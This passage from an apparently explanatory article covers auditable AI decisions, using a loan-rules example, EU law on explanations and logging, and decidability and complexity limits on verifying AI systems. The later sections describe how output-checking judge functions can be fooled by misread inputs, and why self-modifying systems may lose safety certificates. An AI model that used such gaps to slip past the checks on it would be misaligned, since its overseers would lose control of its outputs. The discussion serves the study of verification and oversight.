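# Decidable and auditable AI decisions: building systems whose decisions can be traced in human-readable form

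## What it means for a machine decision to be decidable, logged and auditable

Kroll, Huey and colleagues observed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016) that computers count votes, approve loans, choose tax returns for audit and grant or deny visas. Some designers of such systems require that every decision follow from stated facts and explicit rules, that the system log those facts and rules, and that a person who was not there be able to work through the decision again. A decision trace is the record of the facts, rules and steps that actually produced one decision. A system is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct its decisions, check them against a standard and challenge them. The word "decidable" comes from mathematical logic, where a yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer.

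### A loan application and its trace

Take a lender with three rules, which its software tries in order. Rule 1 refuses a loan if the applicant's debt payments exceed 40% of income. Rule 2 approves it if they are at most 35% and the applicant has had a job for at least 12 months. Rule 3 sends every other case to a loan officer. An applicant earns €2,400 a month, pays €900 a month on debts and started work 8 months ago. The software produces this trace:

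| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | income €2,400; debt payments €900; employment 8 months | from the application form |
| Calculation | 900 ÷ 2,400 | 37.5% |
| Rule 1 | Is 37.5% above 40%? | No, so no refusal |
| Rule 2 | Is 37.5% at most 35%? Is 8 at least 12? | No and no, so no approval |
| Rule 3 | Did both earlier rules fail to apply? | Yes, so the case goes to a loan officer |

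The applicant can use this to dispute a fact, such as a debt she paid off last month, or to argue that the 12-month condition is unfair to people in their first job. She can also work out what would change the result. If her payments fell to €840 a month, exactly 35% of her income, she would qualify for approval under Rule 2 after four more months at work.

The lender could instead use an opaque model, a learned model whose parameters do not show why it gave an output. Given the same three numbers, it returns a score of 0.62, below the 0.70 the lender requires for approval. The score does not show whether the debts or the short employment lowered it. The lender could add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the decision, usually by ranking the inputs by their apparent influence. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the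 limits of such explanations with a credit denial. The usual methods report that some feature had high importance, but the applicant needs to know that her debt-to-income ratio passed a particular threshold. The survey interprets financial regulation as implicitly calling for this kind of causal reason.

### Three properties that can come apart

Discussions of traceable decisions often fail to distinguish three properties: the procedure always reaches an outcome, an algorithm can answer questions about the procedure, and an outsider can reconstruct a past decision. The lender's rules have all three as long as the lender keeps the traces, but small changes can remove one property without removing another.

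Without Rule 3, the software returns nothing for the applicant at 37.5%. A program can still settle questions about the two remaining rules. To check whether any applicant would go without an answer, it searches for values that satisfy neither rule. It finds all applicants with a ratio above 35% and up to 40%, and those at or below 35% who have worked for less than a year.

A procedure can answer every applicant and still raise questions about its behavior that no general method can settle. In a contrived case, a lender numbers its applications without limit. For application *n*, it runs a fixed program for *n* steps, refuses the loan if the program has stopped by then, and approves it otherwise. Every applicant gets an answer, but whether the lender ever refuses anyone depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for all programs, and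 Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that a guarantee of halting makes a system's other properties decidable too. This is true for a system whose input has a fixed length of *L* bits, such as an ordinary neural network, because a checker can try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. It is false for the numbered applications, because the numbers have no upper limit. Even where it is true, the search can require an absurd amount of computation, as Melo and colleagues accept. If the loan model reads three 32-bit numbers, *L* is 96 and there are about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> inputs. At a billion checks a second, the search would take about 2.5 trillion years. A question is tractable only if it can be settled with a practical amount of computation, and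 many decidable questions are not tractable by this kind of search.

Reconstructing a decision requires good records as well as clear rules. Suppose the lender lowers the limit in Rule 1 from 40% to 38% and stores only final outcomes, without dates or reasons. Both versions of the rules are clear, but if the file shows a refusal for an applicant at 39%, nobody can later establish whether the new Rule 1 refused her or the old rules sent her to a loan officer, who then turned her down. Kroll and colleagues note that programmers have long used the time of day as the starting value for random sampling, and that nobody can reproduce the output of such a program unless the time is recorded as an input. They add that somebody can rewrite a log, like any other file, to describe events that never happened.

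Conversely, a procedure can be well recorded even if it is not guaranteed to stop. An AI agent, meaning a language model that a program calls repeatedly in a loop, may run forever, and Melo and colleagues point out that the loop can remove guarantees that held for a single call. If the operator stores every input, output and random choice, an engineer can still replay the runs that finished.

Researchers disagree about what counts as reconstruction. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to work out which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. An opaque model can largely meet that standard, because rerunning it with the recorded weights, software version and input produces 0.62 again. Guo and colleagues ask for a chain of reasoning that a human can follow, which reproducing the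 0.62 does not provide. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) finds a similar spread in engineering standards. One definition is how far anyone can establish a relationship between, say, a requirement and a test, and another is how far each element of a product establishes its reason for existing. The paper objects that the records do not include any assessment of whether that reason is good. Kroll and colleagues concede the same about their own proposals, which aim at what they call procedural regularity, the consistent use of announced rules in every case. A lender can apply its 40% limit to everyone even if the limit is a poor one.

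### Rules, neural networks and mixtures of the two

The lender's rules are a symbolic representation, meaning knowledge written as explicit statements that both people and programs can read. A program that works with such rules, often called an inference engine, compares their conditions with the known facts, adds the conclusions that follow and repeats until it reaches an answer. The list of rules it used makes up most of a trace of the decision.

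A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple non-linear function and sends the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The main advantage is that nobody has to write down what a payslip looks like. The drawback for an auditor is that the network's treatment of debt is spread over many weights, each of which also affects other things.

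Some learned models, called readable models, are small enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. For instance, a program might learn from old loans to give two points for a low debt ratio and one for a year in work, and to approve anyone with three. A clerk could apply these rules by hand. Size and wording matter more than notation. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, warns that symbolic form alone does not make a model understandable, and that the number of conditions, the depth of a tree and the names of the terms all affect whether people can follow it. Ten thousand rules about variables named x1 to x400 would be unreadable even though they are symbolic.

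A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules. The lender might let a network read scanned payslips and pass the figures to the three rules, a step known as fact extraction. If the network misreads €2,400 as €2,100, the debt ratio becomes 42.9% and Rule 1 refuses the loan. The decision is then wrong even though the trace is complete and every rule in it is correct. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2026) also counts DeepMind's Alpha systems and language models that call external tools as neurosymbolic. Many prominent systems therefore already qualify, so the label alone is weak evidence that anyone can audit them.

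### From expert systems to learned models and back

Traceable decisions were normal in the AI of the 1970s and 1980s. The field's commercial successes were expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules engineers had collected from human specialists. MYCIN, a medical system, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, configured customers' orders with a system that grew to about 2,500 rules and had handled 80,000 orders by 1986.

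In an early credit application, American Express built the Authorizer's Assistant to advise staff on card purchases that its ordinary software would not approve on its own. According to Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, one screen listed the conclusions behind each recommendation, with a short account of the company policy that justified each conclusion. In validation tests, the system handled 96.5% of transactions correctly, against an average of 85% for human authorizers. Kingston does not explain what counted as correct, so the figures may mostly measure agreement with company policy. That policy changed several times during development, and the software's structure made it easy to update the system to match.

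*The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) describes a companion system, introduced in 1991, in which statistical models picked out risky accounts and a rule-based program advised the analyst who reviewed them. The program took into account, for example, that a collection method legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine. A review had previously needed 22 computer transactions on average, but now one transaction assembled the data and the advice. By then the older system settled some charges by itself and referred the rest to a person with its advice, so the lender's Rule 3 has a real precedent. Managers could also give the Credit Assistant more authority to decide alone when volumes were high, so an auditor would need to know how much authority it had on the day of a decision, as well as the rules.

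Expert systems lost ground because specialists' time was scarce, large rule collections were hard to maintain, and hand-written rules handled images, speech and other noisy material worse than learned models did. According to Stan and colleagues, developers largely set explanation aside during the 1990s and 2000s, and gains in accuracy often came at its expense, although some researchers dispute that the two have to conflict. They date the revival of interest to the mid-2010s, when the European Union adopted its data protection regulation and the American defence research agency DARPA started a programme on explainable AI, both in 2016. The EU's AI Act has since required providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging. Research has moved in the same direction. Of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, about 45% describe hybrids with symbols inside the working system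 and 29% extract rules from a network after training. The turn towards hybrids came after 2020.

### Verification, traceability and correction

Guo and colleagues organise this research around three capabilities. Verification means being able to prove that a property holds for all possible inputs. Traceability means being able to reconstruct how the system reached a decision. Correction means being able to change the system's behaviour reliably without retraining all of it.

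Under the lender's rules, nobody with a debt ratio above 40% ever gets a loan, because Rule 1 refuses them before an officer sees the file and no ratio is both above 40% and at most 35%. This is a proof that also covers future applicants. The lender can answer the second question by reading the trace. To correct the rules, the lender can cut the employment condition from 12 months to 6 with a single edit and see at once whom it affects. The applicant with 8 months would still go to an officer, since their debt ratio of 37.5% is above 35%. With a neural network, the lender would normally have to retrain, and the scores of unrelated applicants might change too.

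The survey rates five families of neurosymbolic design on the three capabilities:

| Design | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network supplies facts and a symbolic component decides | Low | High | High |
| Logical constraints shape the network's training | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A network's probabilities feed a logic program | Medium | High | Medium |
| A theorem prover decides and a network suggests what to try | High | High | Low |
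| A language model consults a database of linked facts | Low | High | High |

No family is rated high on all three. The ratings are the reviewers' judgements, not measurements, and a couple of them look generous. Where a network supplies the facts, "high" traceability covers only the steps after the network has read the payslip. Where a language model consults a database, an auditor can see which facts the system retrieved, but Guo and colleagues concede that the model may ignore them, in which case the list does not explain the output. The survey also included only studies that proposed or evaluated a neurosymbolic design for at least one of the three purposes. It is a useful overview of those designs, but it cannot support its stronger claim that they are necessary, because it did not compare them with plain rule systems or carefully logged networks.

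### The case for the goal and the main doubt

The case for building traceability in from the start is that outsiders can do little later. Kroll and colleagues argue that the tools available during design are far more powerful than anything an overseer can add to a finished system. They also argue that publishing the rules is not enough, since a loan applicant can still wonder whether the lender used the published rule in her case. Current governance standards leave a similar problem, because they check that a company has a process for managing risk rather than checking actual decisions. Guo and colleagues call this the audit gap. For software that acts on its own, Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that an explanation computed afterwards comes too late if the action is irreversible. Yang proposes readable checkpoints inside the computation,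 where someone can inspect a value, such as the amount of a refund, and change it before the software acts.

The main doubt is whether enough of a good decision can be written as rules. Despite its test results, the Authorizer's Assistant could infer nothing from the name of the shop where a customer was standing, and Kingston notes that it could make no allowance for a card-holder whose wife had just had a premature baby in winter. Yang shares part of this doubt. A large network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by assigning them to directions that overlap slightly, and it would lose most of that capacity if every direction had to carry one readable meaning. Yang also does not expect people to write a universal rule system by hand, and cites the Cyc project, which attempted something similar in the 1980s. Yang therefore proposes a few checkpoints and leaves the rest opaque.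 The lender's Rule 3 is a similar compromise. The applicant's trace is complete until her case reaches the loan officer, and her loan then depends on a judgement that no rule describes. The lender can ask the officer to write out reasons if one case in fifty reaches that stage, but if half do, the officer is making most of the difficult decisions.

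## Fixing what the record must be able to answer

If the loan officer refuses the applicant whose debt payments take 37.5% of her income, the applicant will want to know why. The lender will want to know whether its rules work as intended, and a supervisor or judge may ask whether the refusal was lawful. If the software turns out to have misjudged hundreds of people, an investigator will look for the fault. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives requirements for explanations from several fields of European law and concludes that each field calls for different properties. A designer should therefore collect the questions before building the log. Many of them can come from existing law.

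### What the applicant can ask

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to the data that organisations hold about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. Academics argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

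The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that she had not received enough information. A Vienna court responsible for enforcing that ruling then appointed an expert to say what information the company had to give her. This included her data, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

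The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to effectively use their right under Article 22(3) of the GDPR to contest it and give their own view. A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining. The court suggested that a scoring company might tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

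A decision trace is therefore more often the source of an explanation than the explanation itself. The lender's three-rule trace is short enough to send to the applicant, but a trace of 300 rules would need a summary. The words "actually applied" mean that the summary must be a faithful explanation, one that reports what produced the output and not merely a plausible reason for it. In CK's case, the reported score contradicted what appeared to be the real profile, and the court held that if the difference was real, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain that too. A lender should store the full trace together with a copy of each explanation it sends, so that somebody can compare them.

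Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data if this would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Trade secrecy can therefore limit who reads the record, but it is not a reason to record less.

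Article 15(1)(h) is aimed at decisions "based solely on automated processing". A refusal under the lender's Rule 1 clearly qualifies. The applicant at 37.5% is a harder case because an officer refused her. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the same court held that a credit agency's score can be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An officer who turns down everyone with an opaque score below 0.70 would probably meet that test, but one who receives a bare referral under Rule 3 and reads the whole file probably would not.

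The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers her either way. Its Article 18(8) has applied since 20 November 2026, through each member state's own legislation, and requires only that the credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. SmarterArticles (2026), in *The Hollow Explanation*, a blog post on these laws, sets out what the consumer can then demand:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision;
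- a chance to express her own point of view;
- a review of both the assessment and the decision.

Other paragraphs of Article 18 affect the record too. The lender must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and according to a European Parliament summary, social networks do not count as an external source. Under paragraph 7 (reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer), a lender cannot later cancel a loan or worsen its terms because it assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. If a neural network misreads a payslip in the applicant's favour, the lender will need the original scan to tell whether the payslip was misread or falsified.

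Article 86 of the AI Act provides a third right, which covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. If an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies someone a loan as a high-risk use. However, Article 86(3) limits the right to cases that other EU law does not already cover, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that for credit scoring, Article 18(8) of the credit directive applies instead. That seems right for consumer loans. Article 86 should matter more in cases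 where no equivalent of the credit directive applies, such as when a manager rejects a job applicant after looking at an AI ranking.

### What the lender, its supervisors and investigators can ask

Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act cover logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who checked the match, but for no other use, including credit scoring. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records only one published standard, on quality management.

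Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Six months would be far too short for a dispute like CK's, in which more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment that settled what the company had to explain.

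The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which left the wording of both articles alone:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging and retention, stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and retention, high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 explanations | 2 August 2026 on the face of the text |

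The last date is disputable. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so the Act's general starting date applies to it. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in that chapter, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

The Act also exempts older systems. If a lender puts a scoring system into service before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The law firm Cooley says the exemption applies by type and model, so a supplier can keep selling units of an unchanged product. A lender could therefore install a model in November 2027, keep its design the same and not be subject to Article 12's logging requirements for years.

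The three hand-written rules might fall outside the AI Act. Its recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules defined entirely by people, but the amended Act lists expert systems as a type of AI system, so it must cover some rule-based programs. A network that reads payslips or produces a score would be much harder to exclude. The GDPR and the credit directive apply to automated processing of personal data in general, so the lender must give explanations under both, whichever technique it uses.

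Supervisors can ask for far more than an applicant can. A data protection authority may demand all the information it needs for its tasks. Cooley notes that national financial supervisors keep the main responsibility for lenders under the AI Act. The July amendment also lets bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority in accessible language and a machine-readable format, so screenshots would be a poor way to provide it.

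The main provision for accident investigators is Article 73, which requires providers to report and investigate serious incidents. These include deaths, injuries and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, so a scoring system that systematically discriminated could qualify. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. An investigator therefore needs the exact versions and the order of events, which a plain-language letter to one applicant would leave out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission consulted on draft guidance for this article in September 2025 but had still not published a final version after the July amendment.

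Canada's rules for banks focus on what banks must show their supervisor. In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. Under Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, the federal supervisor expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, grade them by risk and monitor them throughout their use. The guideline gives refused borrowers no right to an explanation, so a Canadian bank could comply with records that only specialists can read. A European lender also needs an explanation the applicant can understand.

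### Whether a lawful explanation helps the applicant

Górski argues that the usual technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies on paper but the consumer learns nothing she can use. A ranking of inputs by influence helps developers look for bugs or bias. In earlier studies by Górski and colleagues, lawyers were unsure what to make of such output, which in one study was text with the influential fragments marked. These studies are only indirect evidence about borrowers, since the participants were legal professionals working on legal material.

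SmarterArticles cites a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. The blog concludes that companies may end up sending explanations that are technically correct, legally defensible and almost useless.

Górski would instead have lenders give a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. Judges are expected to justify their decisions without describing their brain activity, but a judge who relies on an expert witness must say more than that the expert reached a conclusion. Górski wants the same from a bank that relies on an outside score.

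The Court of Justice's standard already addresses much of this criticism. Because the explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision, a company that sends her an unintelligible chart of weights has probably broken the law. Górski relies on the SCHUFA case and on national rulings, including an Amsterdam appeal court ruling that required disclosure of only the weights a system gives each factor across all cases. As Górski points out, income might carry half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular application. Overall weights alone now seem unlikely to satisfy a duty to explain the principles applied to reach a specific result. Górski does not discuss *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so the paper's complaint is stronger against company practice than against current law.

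Part of the criticism still holds, because an explanation can be faithful and easy to understand without showing that the rule behind it is reasonable. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board ask companies to say why they consider each category of data pertinent, and the credit directive requires the information to be necessary and proportionate to the loan. A lender should therefore expect to defend its 12-month condition. The applicant also has little way to check the explanation herself. The court did not adopt the expert's proposal to give CK other scores for comparison, so an applicant who suspects that an explanation is false will usually need an authority or a judge to examine the full record.

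### The evidence may belong to someone else

In CK's case, the phone company refused the contract but the scoring company had the formula. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, write that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence. One decision may depend on a model, a cloud service, outside data and the user's own business rules, each controlled by a different company. They observe that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, its instructions, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds and any later processing. The supplier may also replace the model, so a test may reveal little about a decision made months later.

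The AI Act deals with part of this problem. The amended Article 25, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. But Article 25 does not entitle a deployer, such as a lender that simply buys a finished scoring system, to the supplier's records.

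Lenders have owed explanations under the credit directive since November 2026, but suppliers' duties under Article 25 begin more than a year later. Until then, and to some extent afterwards, a lender has to secure access by contract. It should at least ask for a version identifier with every score, notice of each update, the thresholds in use and the right to have old cases rerun.

### Eight questions for the loan

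The lender can draw questions from these provisions and check whether its own records answer them before anyone else asks. The evidence below is for the applicant at 37.5%.

| Question | Main legal source | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which facts about her did the software use, and where did each come from? | GDPR, Article 15(1); credit directive, Article 18(3) | Income of €2,400, payments of €900 and 8 months' employment, each linked to the form or scan that supplied it |
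| 2. Which rules did it apply, and what did each one produce? | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The dated version of the rules, the 37.5% calculation and the result of each check |
| 3. What different facts would have changed the result? | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | A second run with payments of €840 and 12 months' employment, which ends in approval |
| 4. What did the software decide, and what did the officer decide? | GDPR, Article 22; credit directive, Article 18(8); AI Act, Article 86 where it applies | The time of the referral, what the officer saw and the officer's written reasons |
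| 5. Why does length of employment matter for this loan? | Credit directive, Article 18(3); data protection guidelines | The document that approved the 12-month condition, with the repayment data behind it |
| 6. What happened after she objected? | GDPR, Article 22(3); credit directive, Article 18(8) | Her statement, the name of the reviewer, the material reviewed and the outcome |
| 7. Does the explanation she received match what happened? | *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | A copy of the letter and a replay, meaning a new run from the recorded inputs and versions |
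| 8. Did the same fault affect other people? | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 73 where they apply | Logs of all applications in the period, including errors, overrides and changes of version |

The lender could answer the first three questions from the trace it already produces if it also stores the source documents and the version of the rules. The answer to question 4 depends on the officer's notes. If the officer writes only "declined", the lender can fully explain why the software referred the application but not why it was refused, and the refusal is the decision she wants to contest.

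## Finding out which questions a computer can settle

Some of the lender's eight questions, such as what the officer wrote, concern one past case and can be answered only from the record. Others, such as what different facts would have changed the result or whether a fault could affect anyone else, require a program to work out how the decision system would treat cases it has never received. Whether a program can do this depends largely on the language the designer writes the system in.

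### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable in general, is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Running the program does not always settle it, since a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. To see that no other method always works, suppose there is a checker that gives the right answer for every program and input. A programmer could use it to write a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. Contrary then loops forever if the checker outputs yes, and stops if it outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker's output says it will do, so the checker is wrong in this case, and no checker can be right in every case.

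The proof of Rice's theorem turns a halting question into a question about some other property of what a program computes. The property must be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it. Suppose an auditor has a tool that reads any program and correctly determines whether it would ever approve a loan for someone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. The auditor wants to know whether some unrelated program *M* stops on an input *w*, and proceeds as follows:

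1. Write a loan program that responds to every application by first running *M* on *w* and ignoring the result.
2. Add an instruction to approve the application once *M* has stopped.
3. Give the text of this loan program to the tool, without running it.

The loan program approves everyone, including people above 40%, if *M* stops, and the program approves nobody if *M* never stops. The tool would therefore determine whether *M* stops, for any *M* and *w*, which no algorithm can do. The same steps work for other properties if the auditor replaces "approve the application" with some behaviour that has the property. If a program that never answers has the property, the auditor uses a behaviour that lacks it and reverses the tool's answer.

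Rice's theorem applies to tools that must handle every program. Step 1 needs a language in which a loan program can run an arbitrary program *M*. The lender's three rules contain only a division and some comparisons, which cannot express step 1, so the theorem does not rule out a complete checker for such rules. Some languages leave out loops for this reason, including Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. A tool can also settle many ordinary programs and report "unknown" for the rest without contradicting the theorem. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the program is longer than 100 lines.

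### Building only from parts that stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of their 2024 preprint, Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose avoiding arbitrary programs. They start from operations that always stop, such as addition, multiplication and the simple functions inside a neural network. Any finite chain of these operations also stops, so a checker could try every possible input, though that search would take trillions of years for the small loan model. They also mention a shorter method for the many networks that divide the space of inputs into regions and act as a linear formula within each. A checker can go through the regions instead of the inputs, but a large network can still have an enormous number of regions.

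Their less demanding proposal is a judge function, which takes an input and a proposed output and returns true or false. If it returns false, the system replaces the output with a safe default that the judge accepts. The lender could let its opaque model propose decisions, have a judge reject any approval with a debt ratio above 40%, and use referral to a loan officer as the default. No such approval could then get through, however the network worked. The judge adds one calculation per application, and the system loses some accuracy when the default replaces a good answer.

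Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge. A ban on discrimination is harder to write down than a 40% limit. A judge that checks one application at a time cannot detect that the lender approves fewer women than men with the same finances, because detecting this requires comparing many decisions. The judge also depends on the accuracy of its input. An applicant who pays €1,100 a month out of an income of €2,400 has a ratio of 45.8%, which is over the limit. If a network misreads her income as €4,200, the ratio becomes 26.2% and the judge allows the approval.

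An agent's loop may never end, which would leave a judge with no output to examine. Even if the loop ends, a judge written for a single call to the language model does not assess the combined effect of fifty calls. A counter that ends the whole run after a set number of steps restores the guarantee of stopping. Melo and colleagues also suggest a utility function in which the penalty for elapsed time eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is much weaker than a counter because it works only if the trained system maximises that function, which someone would first have to verify.

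They recommend keeping the number of cases within a tractable limit, such as 2<sup>80</sup>. That limit is optimistic too, because one computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to check them all.

### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) is a direct reply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle questions about one fixed, finite system, but argues that the resulting certificate covers only that system. One argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no general method can certify a system across all possible finite hardware. A lender, however, needs to know only about the rules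 and machines it uses.

The argument about self-modification is more relevant. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a procedure that takes a program and produces its successor, and asks whether the program's safety status stays the same after one step. If the procedure depends only on what the program computes, then so does whether its status stays the same. As long as some programs keep their status and others don't, Rice's theorem applies, and no algorithm can settle the question for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if a program is known to be safe now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will be, and that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate.

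This conclusion goes further than the proof, which also covers programs whose present safety is unknown. The conclusion fails in the paper's own example, where a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and each modification keeps only the answer to input 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe at the next step, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. Whether the conclusion holds depends on which changes the procedure can make. It does hold for some other procedures, such as one whose new version runs an arbitrary program to the end before it answers any input.

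The lender's rules change only when a person edits them, and the lender can check each version before using it. The lender could also allow some automatic changes. For example, the software might be allowed to reset the limit in Rule 1 each month to any whole percentage from 36% to 40%. There are only five possible versions, so a checker can confirm in advance that all five refuse everyone above 40%. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem does not apply to a system restricted to a suitable set of permitted changes, but notes that the restriction makes the system less flexible. Gumbau Mezquita also warns that a new version is uncertified if it runs before its check has finished. The lender can keep the old version running until the check is done.

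Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a program can pass any finite set of tests and fail on every other input. This matters to an auditor who relies on 10,000 sample applications. A checker can avoid this limit by reading the rules instead of testing outputs, as in the short proof that nobody above 40% ever gets a loan. The paper doesn't account for this when it extends the result to every checker that finishes in finite time, on the ground that nobody can inspect infinitely many outputs.

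### How hard the checking is

Decidable questions differ greatly in cost. Complexity theory groups them by how the work grows with the size of the system:

- **P** contains problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.
- **NP** contains problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. An example is whether the rules ever refuse somebody they should approve, since one such applicant proves it. Finding that applicant may take very long.
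- **PSPACE** contains problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, but possibly exponential time.
- **NEXPTIME** is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" can be exponentially long.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class.

Rules that combine yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not" lead to satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. The lender's rules also use linear arithmetic, in which conditions may add unknowns and multiply them by constants. For example, "payments exceed 40% of income" means payments > 0.4 × income. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, decides such questions with automata that read real numbers as infinite strings of digits. The lender should avoid rules that multiply unknown whole numbers of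 unlimited size together, since no algorithm can settle every question about those.

Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once a checker has identified which units output zero, the rest of the network is linear. But *n* units allow up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking such networks is NP-complete, the same complexity class as checking propositional rules.

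A computer can check a network even when people can't read it. Bollig gives two example networks, each with two inputs and three hidden units. The first computes the larger of its inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. Bollig says it is less clear what this one computes. A solver could still determine whether its output stays within 0.5 of the larger input for all inputs from 0 to 100.

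Two further studies cover more complicated networks. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) examines graph networks, which classify linked items such as bank accounts connected by transfers. These networks are quantized, meaning they store numbers with few bits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines transformer encoders, which read a whole text and classify it. The table shows how hard it is to determine whether at least one input produces a particular output.

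| System | Difficulty | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Rules over yes-or-no facts | NP-complete | Standard result |
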